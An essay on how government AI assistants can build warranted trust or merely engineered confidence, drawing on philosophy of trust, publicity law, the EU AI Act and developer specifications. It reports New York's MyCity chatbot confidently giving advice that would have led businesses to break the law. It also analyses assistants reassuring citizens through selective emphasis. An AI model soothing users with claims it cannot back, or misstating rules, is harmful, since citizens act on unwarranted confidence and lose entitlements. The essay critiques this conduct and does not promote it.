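# Warranted trust and engineered confidence when AI speaks for institutions

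## What is warranted trust in an institution?

Warranted trust in an institution is trust that a person holds because the institution is competent, honest and reliable, and would lose if the institution stopped being so. Governments and other public bodies increasingly use AI assistants that speak in the institution's name to answer citizens' questions about taxes, benefits, permits or health care, and many hope the assistants will also build trust. Trust helps citizens when the institution deserves it and can hurt them badly when it does not. An assistant that talks well may raise trust in either case.

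Suppose a benefits agency has stopped a woman's disability payment, and she asks the agency's assistant whether the agency will handle her appeal fairly. The assistant replies that experienced staff review every appeal carefully and impartially. Reassured, she files the appeal without paying anyone for advice. But her belief may have no connection to how the agency really treats appeals, including whether somebody new opens the file and reads the medical evidence. If the staff had spent the past year rubber-stamping refusals, the assistant could have given the same answer, and she would have been just as reassured.

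In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between actual and perceived trustworthiness, because people judge how trustworthy an AI is from whatever cues they have, some of them irrelevant. They also separate the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour, since people sometimes say they trust a system but don't use it, or call it untrustworthy but follow its advice.

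### What trust adds to reliance

To trust someone is to rely on them for a particular task and be open to disappointment if they fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on another's good will. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time. Baier also describes shoppers who keep buying from the local shop after a poisoner has tampered with its food, because they have nowhere else to go: "We can still rely where we no longer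 trust." Many benefits claimants are in the same position. For Baier, trusting someone always means leaving something you value within their power to harm. For a woman appealing a benefits decision, that is her income.

Russell Hardin's rival account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not require good will. It holds that we trust people whose interests include our own. A trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue, and so has a selfish reason to look after the other party's interests. The standard objection is that someone can want a relationship to last for a bad reason. The encyclopedia's example is an employer who treats women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He is dependable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

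Neither account fits a benefits agency very well. Baier's depends on good will, but an agency has no feelings towards a claimant, and critics point out that people trust strangers without presuming any good will. Hardin's requires the agency to care about keeping the relationship, but the claimant cannot go elsewhere, so on his view she seems to have little reason to trust it. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (Festenstein, 2020) offers an account that suits institutions better. On this account, to trust officials is to attribute a commitment to them and rely on them to meet it, whatever their motives. An agency that runs an appeals process has committed itself to deciding appeals properly. If it does not, the claimant has grounds for complaint, which Kant's neighbours would not have had if he had missed his walk.

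### Well-placed trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from that year's Reith Lectures on BBC radio, addressed the widespread talk of a "crisis of trust". She starts from the premise that nobody can have complete guarantees. Auditors check accounts, for example, but someone has to trust the auditors. People need trust only where they lack proof, so they will sometimes trust the wrong party and need to place their trust with care.

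This changes what a public body should aim for. O'Neill argues in her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well; misplaced trust serves whoever is duping them. A decade after her Reith Lectures, she suggested in *Which comes first* that the perennial question "How can we restore trust?" may miss the point. An agency could restore trust in its appeals by deciding them better or by hiring a better public relations firm, and a survey that counts trusting citizens would not distinguish between the two. In her broadcast *Trustworthiness Before Trust*, O'Neill recommends asking how to measure trustworthiness instead. She warns that citizens must judge from incomplete evidence, "which the masters of spin and PR may be massaging".

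Trustworthiness, in O'Neill's account, means competence, honesty and reliability in a specific matter. For the appeal, competence means staff who know the rules and can read a medical report. Honesty means that the agency does not misstate its reasons or the claimant's chances. Reliability means that it treats an obscure case the same way as one a newspaper is following. An agency that has these qualities in one matter may lack them in another, and can pay people on time every month while handling appeals badly. O'Neill says she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and complains that pollsters push people to average such judgements into one answer.

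She is also wary of inferring trust from behaviour. People who say they distrust the water company but drink from the tap, when they could buy bottled water, probably do trust it. But where people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence either way. A claimant has only one benefits agency, so the number of people who use its assistant is very weak evidence of how many trust it.

### Trust that follows performance

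O'Neill's argument leaves open how to tell whether a particular person's trust is of the right sort. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), a computer science paper, gives the most usable answer. It defines a contract as what a person trusts a system to do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it, and a person's trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes the trust. To test this, we can imagine changing only the system's ability to keep the contract. If the person's trust would stay the same, it is unwarranted.

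Their example is an AI model with a handsome interface. Good models tend to have good interfaces, because a large budget pays for both. But someone who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, since the interface would look the same. That trust is therefore unwarranted, even while the model performs well.

Polished prose is weaker evidence of a well-run institution than it may once have been, because an agency can now buy it from an AI company whatever the state of its appeals department. The user was arguably not being silly, since polish is a clue to quality if the two usually go together. Perhaps they did when only a well-run organisation could afford to answer every letter clearly and courteously.

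So trust can be correct but unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate to what the system can do, but that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If the agency in the example is fair, the woman's trust will not be betrayed, but only because she was lucky. Philosophers sometimes use "warranted" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts trust as warranted if it rests on good evidence or if the trusted person is trustworthy. The causal sense is more demanding than the second condition, because it also requires the trustworthiness to be the reason for the trust.

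The opposite of warranted trust is engineered confidence, which is trust raised by means that would work just as well if the institution did not deserve it. The reassuring sentence about experienced staff may be an example. This definition helps us know what to look for, but it is not enough to tell in practice whether an institution has shown that it deserves trust or has only manufactured it.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways trustworthiness can cause trust. A person may see that the reasoning matches what good reasoning should look like, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. Or she may see results, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Results warrant trust only if a system incapable of keeping the contract could not have passed the test that produced them. For an appeals office, the counterparts are the written reasons for its decisions and its record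 when a court or an ombudsman reviews those decisions.

They also propose an experiment in which researchers measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted, so warrant is a matter of degree. However, their formal definition requires only that trust change, so trust that rose as an agency got worse would count as warranted. Warranted trust in an institution has to rise and fall with the institution's trustworthiness.

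Jacovi and colleagues developed this account for trust in AI models, and it is harder to apply to the institution behind the AI. Researchers cannot make a benefits agency perform badly for a month to see whether claimants notice, so they have to compare offices, years or countries, or describe invented agencies to volunteers. The causal path from performance to trust is also longer. Someone who uses a model every day sees it fail, but a claimant may see one appeal decision in her life, and otherwise depends on published statistics, journalists, advice workers and neighbours. If these sources stop providing information, her trust cannot follow the agency's performance, however careful she is.

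### Too much trust and too little

*In Praise of Skepticism*, by the political scientist Pippa Norris (2022), compares trust with trustworthiness at the level of whole countries. Norris judges governments by competency, integrity and impartiality. This is close to O'Neill's list, but adds impartiality, which is most of what a claimant wants from an appeal. Trust and trustworthiness can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The names below combine Norris's with those on the blog of The Political Quarterly, where "compliant trust" means trusting an agent that does not deserve it.

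| | The agency decides appeals fairly | The agency does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The citizen trusts it** | Skeptical trust: she appeals and gets a proper hearing | Credulous trust: she appeals without help and loses a case she should have won |
| **The citizen does not trust it** | Cynical mistrust: she has a good case and never files it | Skeptical mistrust: she finds an adviser and keeps copies of everything |

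Cynical mistrust is as much an error as credulous trust, and it might harm this claimant more, since an appeal she never files cannot succeed. An assistant that answered every question with a list of the agency's failings would encourage that mistrust. But distrust can also be right. Jacovi and colleagues call distrust warranted when it comes from the system's real inability to keep the contract, and they argue that developers should want users to have it. An agency with a bad appeals office should likewise want claimants to distrust that office.

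The table records only whether trust and trustworthiness match. It does not distinguish a woman who trusts a fair agency because of its record from one who trusts it because the assistant was kind. Both belong in the top left corner. To tell them apart, we have to ask what causes their trust. *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022), a working paper, provides evidence on this question at the national level, using surveys from around 80 societies between 2017 and 2021. People who thought that their political system worked well and that corruption was rare trusted their government more. This was about equally true in open societies and in closed ones, where the state censors the media. When Norris replaced citizens' opinions with expert ratings of corruption control, government effectiveness and the rule of law, she found that better-rated governments enjoyed more trust in open societies,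 but she found no such relationship in closed ones.

Taken together, these results suggest that closed societies resemble the case of the assistant's reassurance on a much larger scale. People who believe the government performs well still tend to trust it, but neither the belief nor the trust has much to do with how the government behaves. A survey showing that satisfied citizens trust their government is therefore no evidence that the trust is warranted, because the same pattern appears where it is unwarranted. The comparison between open and closed societies is limited because countries differ in many ways besides press freedom, and nobody changed a government's quality to see what would happen. A review of Norris's book, *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), adds that dividing countries into two groups puts Croatia in the same group as China.

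The reviewer also objects to the word "credulous" because it suggests that citizens are too eager to believe, when people under a state-controlled press have little else to go on. That seems right, and it matters for assistants. A claimant who believes the official assistant because she has no other source is not gullible, and the responsibility lies with whoever decided what the assistant would tell her.

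### The assistant and the institution

The woman with the appeal can trust the assistant to state the rules and deadlines correctly, and she can trust the agency to decide her case fairly. These are different contracts, and either can fail alone. If the assistant accurately reports that the agency loses files and misses its own deadlines, she has reason to trust the assistant but not the agency. An excellent agency may also have a chatbot that gets deadlines wrong.

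Flanders and Nungsari (2026) argue in *Conditional Values* that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. Trust in institutions may make people readier to accept AI because they expect someone responsible to oversee it. Distrust can have the same effect if people think officials are corrupt and see a machine as a cleaner alternative. Growing acceptance of an agency's AI assistant therefore doesn't show that citizens trust the agency more.

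The grounds for trust differ as well. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that trust in chatbots often comes from fluent language, apparent empathy, quick and consistent replies and ease of use. Features like these are trust cues, which raise trust without being evidence about performance. Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose objectives the deploying organisation sets. That comparison is sometimes too harsh for a public body, which may sincerely want claimants to get what they are owed. But a pleasant conversation with its assistant is still only weak evidence about the assistant and no evidence about the appeals office.

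Some philosophers, as Everett and colleagues report, argue that people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, and not trust it, because trust requires a party with motives or commitments. This dispute matters less when the assistant speaks for an agency, because an organisation of people stands behind it and can break its word. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, distinguishes the layers of such a service using the example of a grandmother renewing her passport through an AI system. A language model proposes the next steps, and the software around it fetches the guidance and files the form. The passport office remains accountable for the process and for correcting mistakes.

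A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly making such predictions. Its developer then shapes its behaviour through post-training, often by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. The operator, which is the body that deploys the assistant, adds a system prompt containing standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the citizen usually does not see. Operators often supply official documents for the model to draw on too. The woman reading the sentence about experienced and impartial staff therefore cannot tell whether it came from a true description of the appeals office, an instruction to sound reassuring, or a habit of reassurance that post-training rewarded.

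## Who tells a government's AI what to say, and which rules limit them?

Several parties share control over an assistant's answers, including the company that trained the model and the officials who judge whether the service succeeds. Some of them could have unintentionally produced the sentence about experienced and impartial staff.

### From training to targets

The developer has the first influence, because post-training sets a tone and level of caution that carry over to every customer's use of the model. Two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish the principles they train towards in the constitution and the Model Spec, respectively. These documents also state how far a model should obey an operator. A developer has little reason to promote trust in a particular benefits agency, but any tendency to reassure users that training gives the model will carry over to the agency's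 use of it.

The operator then writes the system prompt, which usually gives the assistant a name, a tone and a job. An official can explicitly tell the assistant to "build trust in the agency", or pursue the same aim more mildly by telling it to stay positive or not to alarm people about delays. If the prompt tells the assistant to explain that the appeals process is fair and independent, that claim looks like a plain fact, and the model usually can't check it.

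An assistant's answers also depend on the documents it is given. In a common design, software searches an approved collection for passages relevant to the citizen's question and gives them to the model before it answers. Singapore's trial assistant uses official government websites and the content of a government support portal, according to SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*. VICA's *Knowledge Bases* lists many agencies supported by another Singapore government bot, including the elections department and the anti-corruption bureau. Official sources make a model less likely to invent rules, and they give citizens something to check. But an agency's website describes how appeals are supposed to work, while the ombudsman's findings and newspaper stories about lost files are published elsewhere. An assistant that reads only the agency's own pages can therefore summarise them faithfully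 and still give a flattering picture without being told to.

Operators also list topics that the assistant must refuse to discuss. Many of these refusals protect people. Chat.Gov.SG, for example, will not assess whether someone is eligible for a scheme, and sends them to the relevant agency. But the claimant might ask how often tribunals overturn the agency's decisions. She at least learns that she must ask elsewhere if the assistant says it can discuss only how to file an appeal, but if it talks about the staff's experience instead, she may not notice that it hasn't answered her question.

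Finally, officials judge the assistant by measures such as satisfaction ratings, trust scores and the number of calls it saves the helpline. In its guidance, the US budget office has for some years had major federal services ask people after a transaction whether it increased their trust or confidence in the service. Suppose an agency tries two answers to the question about appeals, and one brings higher scores and fewer calls. Officials will probably keep that answer, though the scores don't show whether it was clearer or only more soothing.

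Testing messages before release raises the same difficulty. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, a tool that tries out government messages on AI personas standing in for citizens. Its example of a message that went wrong is a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. The women in it were cleaning, home-schooling and looking after children while the only man relaxed on a sofa, and the public took away a message about gender roles. GovTech wants to check whether people will understand a message as its writers intended. That is a worthwhile aim, but an agency could use the same kind of tool to find the wording that most reassures the personas.

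### Why governments want trust

Governments have a practical reason to want trust. The OECD, a policy forum of mostly rich democracies, argues in *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) that trusted governments can enact reforms more easily and rely less on enforcement. In its survey of 33 member countries, conducted mostly between September and November 2025, an average of 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low trust or none. In the countries that took part in all three rounds of the survey, the share with high or moderately high trust fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then rose to 42.7% in the latest round.

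The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, put the same question to Americans in spring 2026. In *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, it reports that only 27% trusted the federal government, down from 33% in 2025 and 40% in 2022. That would place the country 31st of 39, level with Latvia, while Switzerland came first with 62%. Trust in official information is falling too. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026) and USAFacts, 16% of US adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care, down from 26% two years earlier. Trust fell particularly sharply among Democrats. When trust shifts along party lines, people may be responding to real changes in the agencies, or only to who is running them.

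Officials could easily conclude from such figures that they need a better way of talking to people. Russell Vought, director of the US budget office, put "public trust" in the titles of two memoranda on AI in 2025: *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* in April and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* in December. Eric Gordon has worked with local governments on public engagement for nearly two decades. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (2026), he doubts that a chatbot could restore trust through a better user experience, a hope he calls "the newest logic". In his experience, governments collect plenty of public comment but do little with it, and a chatbot adds another way to talk at people.

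The OECD's results give some support to both sides. Trust in the national government is only slightly associated with people's views of their everyday dealings with government, and much more strongly with their views of how it makes large, long-term decisions. Everyday dealings matter much more for trust in the civil service and local government. So a helpful assistant might well raise trust in the office that runs it, but there is less reason to expect it to restore trust in the national government. American opinion shows a similar split. *Trust in government is sinking* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that as overall trust fell in 2026, a record 65% of respondents called most civil servants competent and 61% thought them committed to helping "people like me".

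Feeling heard seems to matter more. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports a gap of 47 percentage points in trust between people who feel that the political system gives them a say and people who do not. This gap does not show that feeling heard causes trust, since people who already trust a government may be readier to believe that it listens to them. The survey defines trust as a person's belief that an institution will act consistently with their expectation of positive behaviour, so its results do not show whether the institution does act that way.

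Ricardo Zapata, discussing the OECD's 2025 report on AI in government in eolas Magazine, said that careful use of AI can support some of the things that drive trust, but that AI is no "antidote" to low trust. More than four in ten people in the OECD survey thought that AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would ensure fairness, privacy and human oversight.

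### Assistants at work in late 2026

Singapore began a public trial of Chat.Gov.SG in August 2026. Officials said it would not replace helplines or the officers who deal with the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Government teams developed it with OpenAI, and the Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* calls it a "Trusted Digital Concierge". The word "trusted" is a trust cue, since a service still in its trial has had little time to earn trust. The assistant's information page is more useful to a citizen because it lists what the assistant cannot do and warns that its translations may contain errors.

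Singapore has also published voluntary guidelines that encourage chatbot providers to display an "info card" covering a chatbot's limits, its reliability, its use of data and ways to report problems. The minister responsible compared the card to a medicine label. A citizen would not learn from these items that the operator had instructed the chatbot to speak well of the operator. The National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board plan to consult the guidelines for their own chatbots, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026).

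Malaysia switched off the chatbot on its MyGOV service in August 2025, the same day journalists found it describing a senior civil servant as a famous Filipino actor and model. The chatbot returned a year later with a promise that it would do more than answer questions, but Wong (2026) found in *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* that it still made mistakes. The US federal government runs a chatbot at America.gov, and Britain has GOV.UK Chat, which answers from the government's website. According to Gordon, hundreds of local agencies in America also use chatbots. One supplier, Citibot, promises them "trusted service". In the Dorchester district of Boston, where many residents distrust official data, community groups are building a neighbourhood chatbot from sources they chose themselves.

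### New York's MyCity chatbot

The best-known failure is the chatbot that Mayor Eric Adams's administration released in the autumn of 2023 to help business owners check New York City's rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. In 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that it confidently gave advice that would have led businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and it could not correctly state the minimum wage.

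The city left the chatbot running. Adams acknowledged its errors but argued that it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). He promised "the best chatbot system on the globe". Officials corrected some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions it would take, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Visitors later had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

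That warning defeated much of the chatbot's purpose. A shopkeeper asks the city's chatbot about the city's rules because the city ought to know them, and its place on the official website gave her a reason to believe answers that nobody had checked. The city's name inspired confidence by itself, and there is no sign that anyone at City Hall instructed the model to do so. The warning was accurate, and a careful reader would rightly have trusted the chatbot less after reading it, but she would still have had to find out for herself which answers were wrong.

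Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, singled out the chatbot in January 2026 while looking for ways to close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after reading the newsrooms' reporting. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". Journalists had found the errors within months of the launch, and the service stayed up for almost two more years.

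### Rules on government publicity

Since the early 1950s, the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to ban spending on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. Congress did not define the phrase, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reads it as covering three things: self-aggrandisement, which exaggerates the importance of an agency or its officials; purely partisan material, which serves a party or candidate; and covert propaganda, which hides the government's part in a message. In 2015 the auditors found that the Environmental Protection Agency had engaged in covert propaganda by arranging for supporters to post a message about clean water that did not identify the agency as its author.

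An assistant that answers under the agency's own name is not covert, and a sentence about experienced appeals staff favours no party. The sentence comes closest to self-aggrandisement, but the auditors give agencies wide freedom to explain and defend what they do. In 2004 they examined government leaflets and advertisements about changes to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. They found notable omissions and other weaknesses but concluded that the material was lawful. They would probably also allow an assistant to mention an agency's strengths and leave out its failings.

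The rule also developed around material that an auditor can read in full. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, so an auditor would need the system prompt and a large sample of conversations to see whether the agency was promoting itself. A breach is a matter between the agency and Congress about misspent money, and it gives nothing to a claimant who relied on the answer.

British rules address the problem more directly. Guidance for government communicators requires publicity to be relevant to the government's responsibilities, objective and explanatory rather than biased or polemical, free of party politics, and worth its cost. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to deceive or knowingly mislead, and the government communication service's policy on generative AI prohibits using it to create misleading content. English councils must take into account a separate code, under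 which they should not pay for campaigns meant mainly to persuade people of a view on a policy question.

Under a standard of objectivity, someone at the agency should be able to produce evidence that its appeals reviews are impartial before the assistant tells claimants that they are. But these rules were written with campaigns and press offices in mind, and a team that builds a benefits chatbot may see its work as customer service and never consult them. The standards also bind the people who write or approve the words, but with an assistant, officials approve the instructions and documents, and nobody approves the sentence that the claimant reads.

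### The American order on "truth-seeking" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions on the language models federal agencies may buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

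The order gives examples to make the case for its rules. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images because, according to the order, its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. The argument is that the government should be slow to regulate the models private buyers use, but has a duty not to spend public money on models that sacrifice truth to an ideology. Vendors also keep some freedom, since they can meet the neutrality condition by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, Vought presented his December memorandum, which put the order into effect, as a way to increase trust, and the memorandum directs vendors to measure and disclose political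 bias.

In *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the order will produce the bias it is supposed to prevent, because companies will have to conform to the administration's own views on subjects such as climate change and gender. The paper lists ways they could do so: block certain topics, instruct the model to take a position, treat chosen documents as authoritative, or train the model on slanted material. An agency could introduce the aim of building trust at nearly the same points. In the Brennan Center's view, the models' answers would sound objective, and people would not realise that somebody had engineered them. It adds that the order's wording is vague enough for agency leaders to press companies to suppress reports of security lapses or conflicts of interest.

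The order's text supports part of this criticism, since the only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which its political opponents tend to favour. The forecast about companies is less certain, because the Brennan Center wrote within days of the order and conceded that it was too early to know how they would respond. Some companies might change only their marketing. Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint about the memorandum that followed, objecting that it requires too little because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny.

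Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, as Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

The "truth-seeking" half is more promising for the woman with the appeal, because a model that acknowledged gaps in its information would tell her that it had no data on how the agency reviews appeals. But the order regulates what agencies buy, and barely addresses what an agency may write in its own system prompt after buying a truthful model. Praise for a benefits office is also neither partisan nor, in the ordinary sense, ideological. A vendor can satisfy the disclosure provision without any claimant seeing the document,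 and the order expressly creates no right that she could enforce in court.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

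The benefits case might meet some of these conditions. The claimant went without an adviser because of what the assistant told her, and losing a disability payment is a serious harm. It would be harder to show that a polite, slightly vague reassurance was a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A regulator would have a much better case if the agency had instructed the model to discourage people from seeking advice. The ban doesn't cover confidence that changes nobody's decision, however the agency produced it.

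Since 2 August 2026, providers have had a separate duty to design their systems so that people who deal directly with an AI know that it is one, unless this is obvious. This duty does not require providers to disclose who wrote the AI's instructions or what those instructions are. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined under the Act, so a government may face a smaller fine for its assistant than a company would, or none.

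### What the developers allow an operator to do

The developers' rules govern more of the conversation than any of these laws, because they shape the model itself. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its model Claude should treat an operator roughly as a new employee treats a reasonable employer, and follow instructions that plausibly have a legitimate purpose even when the operator gives no reason. An operator can give Claude another name and personality, confine it to certain tasks, and have it decline certain questions or keep its instructions confidential.

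The operator cannot turn Claude against the people it is talking to. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. Under the constitution, deception includes false impressions that Claude creates through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication.

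OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and developers (OpenAI's word for operators) outrank users. Under the December 2025 edition, the model should by default neither lie to users nor withhold facts that would materially change their understanding. A developer's explicit instructions can override parts of that default, such as by giving the model a human name and persona. Other limits hold whatever the developer instructs. The model must not mislead users about whether it has confidential instructions, and OpenAI prohibits using its models for large-scale manipulation.

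Neither document covers instructions to promote trust in the operator. Anthropic wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it, which is very close to the idea of warranted trust, but the passage does not mention the institution behind the AI. Anthropic also asks Claude to be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else. The constitution has no matching sentence about operators, so when the operator is a benefits agency, the general rules on honesty apply. Those rules would forbid claims that Claude knew to be false, and probably a slanted selection of true ones.

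The Model Spec is more permissive. It forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by emphasising facts selectively or concealing relevant ones. But this rule covers only the model's own agenda, and developers may generally ask the model to adopt theirs, within limits such as a ban on political persuasion targeted at particular people or groups. An agency's wish to be trusted is an ordinary agenda of this second kind.

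Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. Even a model that followed them perfectly would often lack the facts it needed. For example, an agency might instruct a model to help claimants understand why they can rely on the appeals process. That request is reasonable if the process is reliable, but the model usually cannot tell from the system prompt, the agency's own pages and the claimant's question whether anyone reads the appeals.

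## Where does showing trustworthiness end and manufacturing confidence begin?

An official who reviews an assistant's answers has to separate those that give citizens good reason to trust from those that only make them feel trust. Policy documents don't help much with this. *Earned, Not Manufactured* (Gulati, 2026) points out that regulators tend to define trust through standards such as transparency and accountability, which often have little to do with why users trust a chatbot.

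There are at least four ways to draw the line. The official can ask how strongly a message supports the claim that the agency deserves trust, whether it would still have its effect if the citizen knew what the agency was doing, how it affects her reasoning, or how the agency chose it. Each test works well in some cases and gives a badly wrong answer in at least one.

### The evidence test

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief held at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and one held at 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

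posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the citizen's belief before she gets the message, and the posterior odds describe what she should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a trustworthy institution is to send the message than an untrustworthy one.

Suppose a citizen thinks her agency is equally likely to be good or bad at handling complaints. Its assistant tells her, "We take every complaint seriously." If 95% of good agencies and 95% of bad ones say this, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she should still think there is a 50% chance that her agency is good.

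Now suppose the assistant shows her a favourable report from an independent auditor. If 80% of good agencies obtain such a report and only 10% of bad ones do, the ratio is 8, so her odds become 8 to 1, or about 89%. A more suspicious neighbour who started at 20% should end up at about 67% after reading the same report. An agency with a good audit therefore shouldn't expect the same level of trust from everybody.

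Confidence beyond what the ratio supports is engineered. If the slogan about complaints raises the citizen's confidence from 50% to 65%, all 15 points are engineered. If the audit raises it to 95%, about 6 points are engineered. Hearing about the same audit in three conversations should not raise her confidence three times, because an assistant that has mentioned it once will probably mention it again whatever the agency is like.

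The absence of a favourable audit report is evidence too. In the example, 20% of good agencies and 90% of bad ones lack such a report, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.22. A citizen who thought there was a 50% chance that the agency was good should lower her estimate to about 18% when she learns there is no favourable report. If she asks about audits and gets the slogan instead, she has some reason to trust the agency less.

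The best argument for this test is that it closely matches the definition of engineered confidence. A bad agency is as likely as a good one to send a message with a ratio of 1, so trust based on that message cannot depend on how the agency performs. The test also gives a degree rather than a yes or no, and it doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives.

Nobody has counted how many bad agencies claim to take complaints seriously, but an official can still learn a lot by asking whether a bad agency would say the same thing.

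In a more serious counterexample, the assistant mentions the audit, but the citizen doesn't take it in. The assistant's soothing manner persuades her instead, and by chance it brings her confidence to exactly 89%. That matches the evidence, but she would also have reached 89% at an agency that had failed its audit. Her trust is correct but unwarranted, and comparing her confidence with the evidence does not reveal that.

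### The disclosure test

A message passes the disclosure test if it would still work on a citizen who knew both its aim and its method. If the agency printed the relevant line of its system prompt above every answer, a citizen who read "Give people the audit results, good or bad, so that they can judge us" would have no reason to trust the answer less. But if the line read "Tell people that appeals are fair, because this reduces calls", the reassurance would probably stop working.

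The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* of 1795. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. In one of his examples, a large state plans to annex a small neighbour that divides its territory, but it cannot announce this principle because other small states would unite against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test is hypothetical, so it does not by itself oblige anyone to publish anything. An action whose maxim passes the test may still be wrong for some other reason.

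Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum apply a similar idea to digital technology. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) calls this view especially influential. The view is appealing because people cannot critically examine an influence they do not notice. A citizen who knows that the assistant has been instructed to reassure her can discount the reassurance.

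An agency that discloses only that its assistant is a machine does not meet the disclosure test, which concerns the assistant's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot had no label, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, and the results ruled out an effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people, however, did reduce persuasion.

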